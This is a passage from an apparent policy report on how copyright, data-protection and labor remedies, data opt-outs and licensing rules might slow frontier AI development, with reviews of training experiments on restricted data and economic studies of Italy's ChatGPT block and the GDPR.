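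An American judge who agreed with the Munich court would not have to order anything destroyed. Section 503 permits an "other reasonable disposition", and according to a legislative note in the U.S. Code (2001), the aim is to avoid needless waste. The judge could order the developer to block certain outputs, retrain by a deadline or pay for a license. With those choices available, destroying a model worth billions of dollars because it contains thousands of books would be drastic.

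### Bans and erasure under data protection law

European privacy regulators can act without suing first. Under the GDPR, a national regulator can limit or ban the processing of personal data, order a company to erase it, and suspend transfers to countries outside the EU. Processing includes collecting data, storing it and training on it, so a ban could stop a training run that uses Europeans' data.

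The GDPR also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a regulator's order.

If a developer has its main European office in Ireland, the Irish regulator normally leads the case. Regulators in other countries can object to its draft decision, and the EDPB settles disputes between them. In an emergency, another country's regulator can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

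The Irish regulator asked the EDPB what should happen to a model if its developer unlawfully used personal data to train it. The answer in *Opinion 28/2024* depends partly on whether the finished model still contains personal data, much as destruction under copyright law depends on whether the weights contain a copy. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to assess each model individually.

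If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. The regulator can still fine the developer for the training. If the model contains personal data and the same developer runs it, the regulator decides case by case whether the original violation affects the later use. A different company that runs the model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and the EDPB expects a more careful check where the risks to people are greater.

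European regulators can issue orders ranging from a fine or a temporary limit on processing to the erasure of unlawfully processed data. The EDPB states explicitly that, as a last resort, they can order a developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself if partial erasure is impossible and the order is proportionate.

### American orders to delete algorithms

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, has made several companies delete algorithms as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete the information it had harvested about Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers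 agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

The FTC issued these orders because the companies had used improperly obtained data to build the algorithms, regardless of whether the algorithms contained anyone's data. If the agency took the same approach to a frontier model, one improperly obtained source could put the whole model at risk, even if nobody could recover any records from the weights.

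The FTC has used the remedy on specialized systems that were much cheaper to replace than a frontier model. Most of the companies settled, so courts have hardly tested the limits of the FTC's power. The agency also has to find that the company acted unfairly or deceptively. Everalbum had misled its users about face recognition, but a developer that scrapes public web pages has usually promised nothing to the people who wrote them.

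### Back pay, employee status and bargaining

A data worker who wins a wage claim gets money. American federal law allows workers to recover two years of unpaid wages, or three if the violation was willful, and courts usually double the amount. If a contractor underpaid 10,000 raters by $5 an hour and each worked 1,000 hours a year, they could claim $100 million for two years, or $200 million after doubling. The doubled amount is two-fifths of the estimated computing cost of a frontier training run, and the contractor rather than the developer might have to pay it.

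Reclassification means that a court or agency rules that a worker hired as an independent contractor is legally an employee. The employer may then owe the minimum wage, overtime and payroll taxes, which raises the cost of all later work. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to adopt rules that presume people working through digital platforms are employees if the platform directs and controls them. These rules could cover some online data labeling. In the United States, reclassification can also give workers the federal right to unionize and bargain collectively, which independent contractors lack.

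Once American employees have a recognized union, their employer has to bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this duty, can order a company to negotiate or to reinstate workers it fired for organizing, but it cannot make the company accept any particular term. Employers generally do not have to bargain over basic decisions about what to produce, although they may have to discuss the effects on jobs. A union that wanted to stop a training run would therefore have to win a contract term that let it do so, or strike for one.

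Remedies for labor violations rarely affect the model because the violation concerns how a company treated workers. A novelist can argue that the weights contain a copy of a book, but a rater who was underpaid for comparing answers normally has no such claim to the ratings. The developer can keep using them after the contractor pays the wages owed. Performers can have a stronger claim if their contracts forbid training on their recordings, because a court might enforce that restriction.

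### How long the remedies take

The best-known copyright cases have moved more slowly than OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. The gaps between these releases shrank from 14 months to three, although GPT-5.1 was a smaller update than GPT-5.

| Case | Filed | First decision on the main copyright claim | Position in late 2026 |
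|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (legal search tool) | 2020 | February 2025 | Appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters in September |
| Getty v. Stability AI | January 2023 | November 2025 | Appeal hearing in November |
| Authors Guild v. OpenAI | September 2023 | None | Awaiting a decision on fair use |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | November 2024 | November 2025 | Under appeal |
| GEMA v. Suno | January 2025 | July 2026 | Not final |

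The German court was the quickest, but OpenAI still released two major models while GEMA's first case was under way. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the case covered only GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In London, Getty asked for the court's order to include a formal warning that disobedience could be punished. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) records that the judge refused, partly because Stability had already retired every version of the model at issue.

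The authors suing OpenAI face a similar problem. The judge removed GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and related models from their case, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors’ copyright suit against OpenAI advance*. The newest model left in the case, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024. Even if the authors won an order to destroy every model still in the case, OpenAI could keep the later ones until someone brought another claim.

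The case is also far from over. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September 2026 the two sides asked for a decision without a trial, and that in November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. In the Ross case, 19 months passed between the trial judge's ruling on fair use and the appeal decision. If the OpenAI judge ruled in early 2027 and an appeal took as long, the result would come in the second half of 2028, about five years after the Authors Guild sued. Supreme Court review could add more time.

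The delay matters less for some remedies. A company still has to pay damages for a model it has retired, although the award may come too late to affect the models it built in the meantime. An injunction against training on particular books can cover all of a developer's future models, so it would do more to slow development than an order against one version.

Workers' remedies are often slow too. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that American unions took an average of 465 days to reach a first contract. The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days after the final order to delete its models, but only after an investigation. European investigations that end in fines or erasure can take years, and companies can challenge the decisions in court.

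A regulator's emergency ban can take effect the day it is issued, as Italy's order against ChatGPT did in March 2023. Such a ban would stop a training run only if the run used personal data from the regulator's country and the developer could not simply leave that data out.

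## Training experiments that leave restricted data out

Leaving data out slows a developer only if its models get worse as a result. Researchers can test this by training two models in the same way, keeping the restricted text out of one, and comparing their scores. The published experiments use models far smaller than those at the frontier, and they test two very different rules. One excludes websites that have objected to AI crawlers, and the other allows only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has licensed for anyone to use.

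### Leaving out websites that object

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in scores between a model trained on a full web dataset and an otherwise identical model trained on the same dataset without the sites that have opted out. The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and excluded sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the pages dated from years earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens, with the largest losses among news, science and health sites.

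Measuring the gap exactly requires two full training runs, one for each model. The team also used a cheaper approximation. They trained a model on the filtered data, made copies of it near the end of training, and finished some copies with restricted text added back. This resembles a developer training on unrestricted text first and buying licenses later.

The models trained from scratch had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered model 42.8. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

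The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers to each question. The filtered model scored 57.5 on it and the unfiltered model scored 52.2, while guessing would give 50. Without that test, the unfiltered model would lead by about 0.3 points. Both leads are small enough to be noise.

The loss is small partly because an opt-out covers a website, while the text on it often appears elsewhere. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. Afterward, 0.267% still did, largely because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. Facts spread more easily than exact wording, so a model can learn about an election without being trained on any particular newspaper.

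The filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false statements written to mislead it. It also did worse on medical knowledge, though less consistently. The team tested this by adding back text from sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central near the end of training. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the extra text raised the score of a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens from 61.4 to 63.0, but did not help one trained on 100 billion (57.4 without it, 57.0 with it). On a set of public health and science claims, the benefit grew from 0.6 points to 2.4. But across a wider set of factual tests, the gap shrank with longer training, so it is unclear whether the medical loss would grow or fade in a larger model.

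### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested a much stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The collection includes research papers, government documents, old books, Wikipedia, open-source code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They left out works licensed only for noncommercial use. They also left out text generated by language models, because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce text that is free to license.

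Researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, beat the one trained on FineWeb, a leading set of unlicensed web pages, on two tests of academic knowledge. It lost on most of the other tests and did clearly worse on everyday common sense. Openly licensed text is rich in scholarship and government records but has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

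The team then trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat Llama 1 and other models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests, and it was especially good at writing code. The second was competitive with Llama 2. Meta released both Llama models in 2023, about two years before the Comma models. Comma therefore benefited from later research into training methods, which may hide some of the performance lost by leaving out restricted text.

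Openly licensed text was already running short at this size. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the researchers repeated their data, using some sources as many as 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, did better on most tests. But it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma model, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of unlicensed text from that of more text. A follow-up experiment, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), trained a smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on Common Pile text alone.

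The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed collection of German text, with about 155 billion tokens. Almost half comes from newspapers, nearly all of them historical, and about another third from public-domain literature. A model trained on it would learn a lot about the nineteenth century but little about modern software.

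The Dutch government is backing GPT-NL, a model trained under a similar rule. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) describes the training data as text used with explicit permission. The openly licensed part contains about 523 billion tokens, including 36 billion tokens of Dutch text found in no other model's training corpus, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026). Publishers have added the archives of more than 30 news titles, which TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) expected to double the supply of high-quality Dutch text. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that news archives and public records still cannot match the web's range of subjects and styles. Developers have finished pretraining the model and begun pilots, and Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports encouraging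 early results on summarization.

### Opt-outs in a larger model

Apertus, a Swiss public project, applied an opt-out rule to much larger models and published its data and training methods. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the larger model needed about 7,000 times as much as one of Fan and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens.

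The Apertus team checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English-language domains and the million largest in other languages. They applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to web pages collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

The team did not train an unfiltered version, so its models can only be compared with other developers' models. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in the same two sizes. The scores below are averages for the models before any later training.

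| Model | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |

The smaller Apertus model leads on facts, while the larger one trails by almost eight points. This fits the idea that restricted text matters more to models large enough to remember it. But the projects differed in many other ways, including how much of their text was in English, and the larger model's training may have been flawed. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found that this 70-billion-parameter model worked better with twice the learning rate, and concluded that the original setting had probably been too low. The learning rate controls how much each batch of text changes the weights, so the original model may have learned too little from the text it did have.

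Version 1.5, released in October 2026, still follows the opt-out rule and adds images and audio. It also shows that the amount of usable data depends heavily on how a rule treats websites that have expressed no preference. Most websites have never said anything about AI training, so a developer can use their text under an opt-out rule but not under a rule requiring a license for every work. In MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with their pictures, removing the sites that had opted out cut the data by about 2%. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's database of robots.txt files would have cut it by about 96%. That 96% is not an estimate of what a licensing rule would remove, because being in the database does not mean that a site has granted a license.

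A licensing rule would also cover copies that an opt-out misses, such as a newspaper article on someone's blog. In a few cases, though, it allows data that an opt-out excludes. Kandpal and colleagues could use Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, because its users publish under an open license, while Fan and colleagues removed it because it blocks AI crawlers.

### The Norwegian test of books and newspapers

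Norway's government wanted to know what copyrighted works contribute to a model before deciding how to pay their authors. Its National Library has digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, so it could run an experiment that few others could. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on 28 Norwegian tasks.

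The main comparison was between a model trained on a base dataset of 40 billion words and one trained on an extended dataset of 82 billion, which included copyrighted books and newspapers. Both models trained for the same number of steps. The extended dataset raised the average score by 6.73%. Some of this gain may have come from other text, because the researchers also added foreign-language material to keep the balance of languages the same. The copyrighted works account for only about 26 billion of the extra 42 billion words.

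The team also trained the base model further on particular kinds of work. Newspapers raised its score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The drop is weak evidence against the value of fiction as training data, because the tests hardly measured creative writing and the model trained on fiction produced more varied text.

The most relevant result for frontier AI is that adding the copyrighted Norwegian text made very little difference when the researchers started with the weights of Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Training on instructions and answers also narrowed the gap between models trained with and without the copyrighted text. Mistral's model may have learned enough from its much larger dataset to make the Norwegian text redundant, or its developer may already have trained it on similar copyrighted material. In either case,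 a developer that already has a strong model would lose less from a new restriction than one starting from nothing.

Some rights holders objected after seeing the results, and the team had to drop about a billion words of newspaper text from the models it released. Those models performed about as well as the originals. According to the National Library of Norway, the government signed an agreement in December 2025 that allows public Norwegian models to train on copyrighted news. The agreement covers only articles that are at least a year old when a model is released.

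### From small models to the frontier

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can retain little of its training data, so leaving some of that data out may have little effect on its performance. Fan and colleagues tested two such models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The unfiltered model answered 28.9% correctly and the filtered one 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Because both small models scored close to chance, the experiment provides little evidence of how much GPT-4o's performance would drop if it were trained without newspapers.

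The small models also had more text available than they could use. Removing 8% of FineWeb-Edu still left far more than 100 billion tokens, so the filtered model trained on other pages instead. A frontier developer that wants to train on nearly all the good text it can find would have fewer pages to substitute.

The experiments are also limited by their tests, most of which cover factual knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. Fan and colleagues say their models were too small to test mathematical and scientific reasoning reliably. None of the experiments measured whether restricted text helps a model break into computers, carry out a week of software work or design a biological experiment, the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk. No developer has published a controlled test at the frontier, which would require two training runs at about $500 million each.

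### How much human text remains

Whether restrictions affect future models also depends on how close developers are to running out of text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for discarding low-quality text and training on good text several times.

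Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens amounted to about 12% of that 300-trillion-token stock in 2025. If the largest datasets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach the size of the full stock in the second half of 2027. Removing 8% of the stock would bring that date forward by only about a month, and removing half would bring it forward by about nine months. This calculation treats all tokens as equally useful, but it shows why opt-outs at their current level do little to reduce a developer's total supply.

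Opt-outs have spread quickly among the sites that developers value most. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the sources of three large training datasets. They found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample, according to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). The same review cites a 2025 count in which 10.6% of the million most popular sites completely blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Among reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 60% block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that respects opt-outs therefore loses a larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

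The numbers could also change suddenly. Many site owners never write their own robots.txt file and rely on their hosting company or a setting it provides. If a few large hosting companies blocked AI crawlers by default, millions of sites could opt out without their owners doing anything.

### Substitutes for scraped text

Frontier developers still use scraped human text for most of pretraining, as far as their limited disclosures show, but they can reduce their need for it in several ways. One is to train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from 2024, took about 40% of its pretraining tokens from synthetic data. It outscored GPT-4o, which had generated much of that data, on difficult tests of science and mathematics. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where developers can check a generated proof or program automatically.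 When successive models train on unchecked output from earlier ones, errors can build up and unusual facts can disappear.

Training on synthetic data still carries some legal risk. If the model that generated the data learned from pirated books, a court could ask whether the generated text is tainted too. A deletion order like those the FTC has issued might also extend to a later model trained on that text.

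Reinforcement learning is another substitute for restricted data, since developers can commission the tasks it uses. The first Apertus models were trained without the automatically checked reinforcement learning that most of their competitors used, and they were comparatively weak at mathematics and coding. Version 1.5 added it, along with an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. Turning that mode on raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by as much as 20 points. By comparison, excluding opted-out data changed the average score in Fan and colleagues' main experiment by 0.3 points.

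Developers can also keep to strict licensing rules when they train a model to follow instructions. *Multi-SFT* (2026) trained models from the European EuroLLM family on permissively licensed examples in several languages. At all three sizes, these models beat the official versions by 0.6 to 2.2 points on multilingual tests. The other models tested benefited less than EuroLLM.

Conversations with users are another large source of training data. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for Claude in 2025. If people sent a chatbot 2 billion messages a day, averaging 50 tokens each, they would produce 36.5 trillion tokens a year, slightly more than Qwen3's whole training set. Much of this would be repetitive or useless, but it would also include corrections, follow-up questions and examples of what people want help with. Only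 a company with many users can collect this much, which favors incumbents.

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 an American judge held that scanning the books and training on them were fair use. Purchased books can improve a dataset without adding much to its size. Ten million books of about 37,000 words each, the average length in the Norwegian experiment, would contain roughly half a trillion tokens, a little over 1% of Qwen3's training set.

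A copyright ruling against scraping would therefore affect less of a developer's training as these other sources supply a larger share of it. The developer would still be open to other claims, because chat logs contain personal data, which privacy regulators oversee, and reinforcement-learning tasks often require paid experts, who can strike or sue over their pay. But a developer can ask its users for permission and sign contracts with its workers, which it cannot do with everyone who has posted on the web.

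### Where restrictions may still matter

Copyright restricts developers most when the material has no close substitute. A model can learn the same fact from many web pages, but a song recording exists only as that recording and its copies. A few large companies own much of the world's commercial music, so a music developer that loses in court may have to negotiate with them. Video is similarly hard to replace. The Common Pile's YouTube transcripts come from about 470,000 hours of openly licensed video. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours every minute, so they upload that much video in about 16 hours. Google, which owns YouTube, can access those uploads more easily than its competitors can.

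Specialist text is another likely bottleneck. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that only 1,431 of 2,657 training articles in a dataset of medical trial reports had permissive licenses. A rule requiring such licenses would remove the other 46%, although a developer could still learn some of their findings from abstracts and reviews. Obscure facts may be harder to recover. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised a test of niche factual questions and dropped those whose source pages belonged to publishers that had opted out of AI use. This cut the test by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. That percentage is almost four times the share of tokens that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu, which suggests that token counts understate the loss of rare information.

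Recent news loses its value while a developer negotiates for it. Norway's agreement leaves out the most recent year of news, so a model that has to discuss last week's events needs newer data. Fan and colleagues found that removing news publishers from the training data did not worsen answers to questions about current affairs, but other sites had had years to repeat the same facts. Developers can also let a finished model search the web, which makes news less important in training but requires access to the publishers' sites whenever someone asks a question.

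Code is much easier to obtain legally, because programmers have published so much of it under open licenses. It makes up about 232 billion of the 523 billion tokens in GPT-NL's public corpus, and the first Comma model beat similar models by a wide margin on programming tests. Even under a rule requiring a license for every work, a developer would have a large supply of code for teaching a model to write software, and knowing how to write software is much of what a model needs to break into it.

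## Statistical studies of lost access to data and AI services

Independent researchers cannot retrain a commercial model without the disputed text. But outside events sometimes cut off access to data or AI for some people, firms or works and not for similar ones. Economists treat these events as natural experiments, comparing the two groups and attributing the difference between them to the restriction.

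Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers make 100 changes to their code each day before a chatbot is blocked in Italy and 95 afterward, while French programmers go from 100 to 103. Italian output fell by 5, but it would have risen by 3 if it had followed French output, so the estimated effect of the block is a loss of 8 changes a day. This assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the block. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups' output moved together beforehand.

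### Books in a pirated collection

The natural experiment closest to frontier AI concerns Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser compiled for training language models. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested six commercial or openly released models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. For each book, they took up to 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. In one passage from the children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the hidden name is "Grover". People score about zero on similar tests, so a correct answer suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

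A direct comparison of books inside and outside Books3 could mislead. If the collection favors popular books, models may do better on those books because of reviews and quotations elsewhere. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used each book's publication year to predict its chance of being in Books3, then checked whether models did better on books with a higher predicted chance. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, probably because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. A book from 2018 is much more likely to be in the collection than one from 2022, for reasons that should have little to do with how easily a model learns it.

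| Model | Average share of names correct | Gain from Books3, in percentage points | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 | None detected |

The reported gain of 21% to 23% for OpenAI's models is relative to a low starting point and amounts to two or three more correct names per hundred passages.

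The estimate could be too high or too low. Training data that ends in 2021 cannot include a 2022 novel from any source, so some of the apparent benefit of Books3 may come from the age of the books. Jia and Nagaraj got the full texts for their test from LibGen, another pirate library. If a developer had also trained on LibGen, its training data would have included many of the comparison books, and the estimate would understate the benefit of having a book's text.

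Matthew Sag, a law professor, raises a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. Earlier researchers had used the same test to detect memorization, and Sag argues that Jia and Nagaraj relabeled it as a measure of performance. The test closely resembles the pretraining task, so scores depend heavily on whether the model has seen the passage. Sag says they reveal "almost nothing" about how well a model summarizes, reasons or follows instructions. Using publication years only improves the estimate of the effect on name recall, so it does not solve this problem.

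Sag is right that the test doesn't measure general performance. A model could become unable to recall any of these names and still write code just as well. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test relatively narrow, though their title and abstract refer to performance without that qualification.

The results help answer whether larger models retain text that small ones miss, a question the small training experiments left open. Llama 70B benefited from Books3 but Llama 8B did not, although Meta probably trained both on similar data. The benefit was greatest for books with few reader reviews. A model can learn the characters of a famous novel from summaries and discussions, but the text itself may be its only source for an obscure one. The estimated effect was negative for the most popular books, a result Jia and Nagaraj describe as puzzling.

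Of the three outcomes, this study best fits the one in which claims only raise costs. Owners of obscure books can ask for more money if developers want models that know those books. The study provides no evidence that losing access to the books would delay a frontier model.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy on March 31, 2023, after an order from the country's privacy regulator, and restored it on April 28. Economists took an interest in the block because the order came without warning and did not apply in neighboring countries. The block stopped people from using a finished model, so studies of it measure the effects of losing a service rather than training data.

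The earliest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered.

A year later they replaced that paper with a larger study that reached a very different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all, over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, but Italian users became less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or other task). Their chance of doing so on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage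 points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, produced more. Their chance of recording any output on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked about two days after the block and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, or had been distracting them. Tests on the preceding week and on the week before Easter 2022 did not show the same pattern.

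The larger study deserves more weight, but eight working days are too few to establish a lasting effect. People could also get around the block. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after it began, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Many of the programmers therefore lost a convenient website but kept access to AI. Chatbots in early 2023 were also much less capable than today's coding agents, so losing a chatbot then would have mattered less than losing a coding agent now.

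These results are not evidence of a slowdown in AI development. Some Italians used workarounds to reach the same American service through another country. This resembles displacement, but only of users, and the study contains no evidence that any AI development moved.

Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in Europe. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI. Over the four weeks of the block, shares in exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than those of their European matches, after adjusting for the performance of less exposed firms. Newer and smaller firms also lost about 7% relative to older and larger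 ones, but the Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly explain a 9% fall by itself. If a firm's shares trade at 15 times its annual profit, four weeks of profit are only about 0.5% of its value. Investors more likely feared further regulation, which would also explain why the exposed shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Their estimate therefore mixes the value of the chatbot with expectations about future rules.

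The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. It reports that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. Researchers can also separate the effects of the technology from those of regulation by studying accidental outages, which give investors no information about future law. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong describes how Lin Pengkai used ChatGPT outages to examine share trading by different groups of investors.

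The block appears to have raised costs for companies that used ChatGPT, with smaller firms bearing more of the increase. OpenAI was not among the firms studied, and a fall in those firms' value does not reduce OpenAI's budget for chips.

### Data storage and computing under the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and remains in force, which gives researchers a longer period to study. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) follows about 37,000 firms from July 2015 to March 2020 through the records of a large cloud-computing provider. It compares firms that used only European data centers with firms in the same industry that used only American ones and had similar cloud usage before the law.

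In the first year under the GDPR, European firms stored about 13% less data relative to American firms, and in the second year 26% less. Their use of computing power fell by 8% and then 15%. Because these declines are relative, a European firm may have deleted no data and only added it more slowly than American firms did. The gap appeared in every industry group and was widest in manufacturing. The results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider, which makes it unlikely that customers had merely switched providers.

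Ordinary European firms cut back on computing as well as data, whereas Matthew Barnett's overhang argument assumes that developers cut off from data keep buying computing power. Demirer and colleagues explain the firms' response by how hard it is to replace data with computing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.44 for software firms, so if data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, these firms reduce their ratio of data to computing by only about 4%. A retailer that holds fewer customer records has less to analyze and needs fewer processors. A frontier developer has other uses for its chips, such as reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, so Barnett's argument may still apply to it.

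The same study estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of data by an average of 22%, including security, record-keeping and the risk of fines. But data accounts for less than a quarter of what these firms spend on data and computing together, and both are small parts of most firms' budgets. Total production costs therefore rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing, 0.2% in services and 0.6% in software. Across the European firms in those industries, the increase totaled €18.1 billion a year.

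This is the clearest case of a legal rule that raised costs, although firms also did less with data. The cost figures cannot be applied directly to a frontier developer, for which computing is a major expense. The cost of data rose less for larger firms and for those that used computing more intensively, which suggests that a frontier developer might cope better than most. But Demirer and colleagues left out multinational firms, partly because those firms can move data and operations between regions. Their study therefore cannot detect the displacement that would matter most for frontier AI.

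### Start-ups, apps and website suppliers

Studies of new companies and products report larger effects. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for European and American technology start-ups across 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The declines were largest for companies up to three years old.

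That first version covered only about four months under the new law. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), also compares Europe with the rest of the world and again finds a decline. The effects were strongest for newer companies, companies that relied on data and companies that sold to consumers. They were much weaker between the law's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the drop in monthly deals was visible within a year of enforcement.

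A relative decline of this kind doesn't show whether investment slowed or moved elsewhere. If an investor cancels a $10 million deal in Berlin, the gap between Europe and the United States grows by $10 million. If the investor spends the money in Boston instead, the gap grows by $20 million, although the total invested has not changed.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less likely to back European start-ups alone or to lead a group of investors, and that role usually involves evaluating the company and negotiating the terms. Their withdrawal is consistent with displacement, but it does not show where the money went. The median European deal in the 2018 study raised only $1.42 million, about 1/350 of the estimated computing cost of a frontier training run.

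*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The missing apps were not all trivial, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. The paper estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

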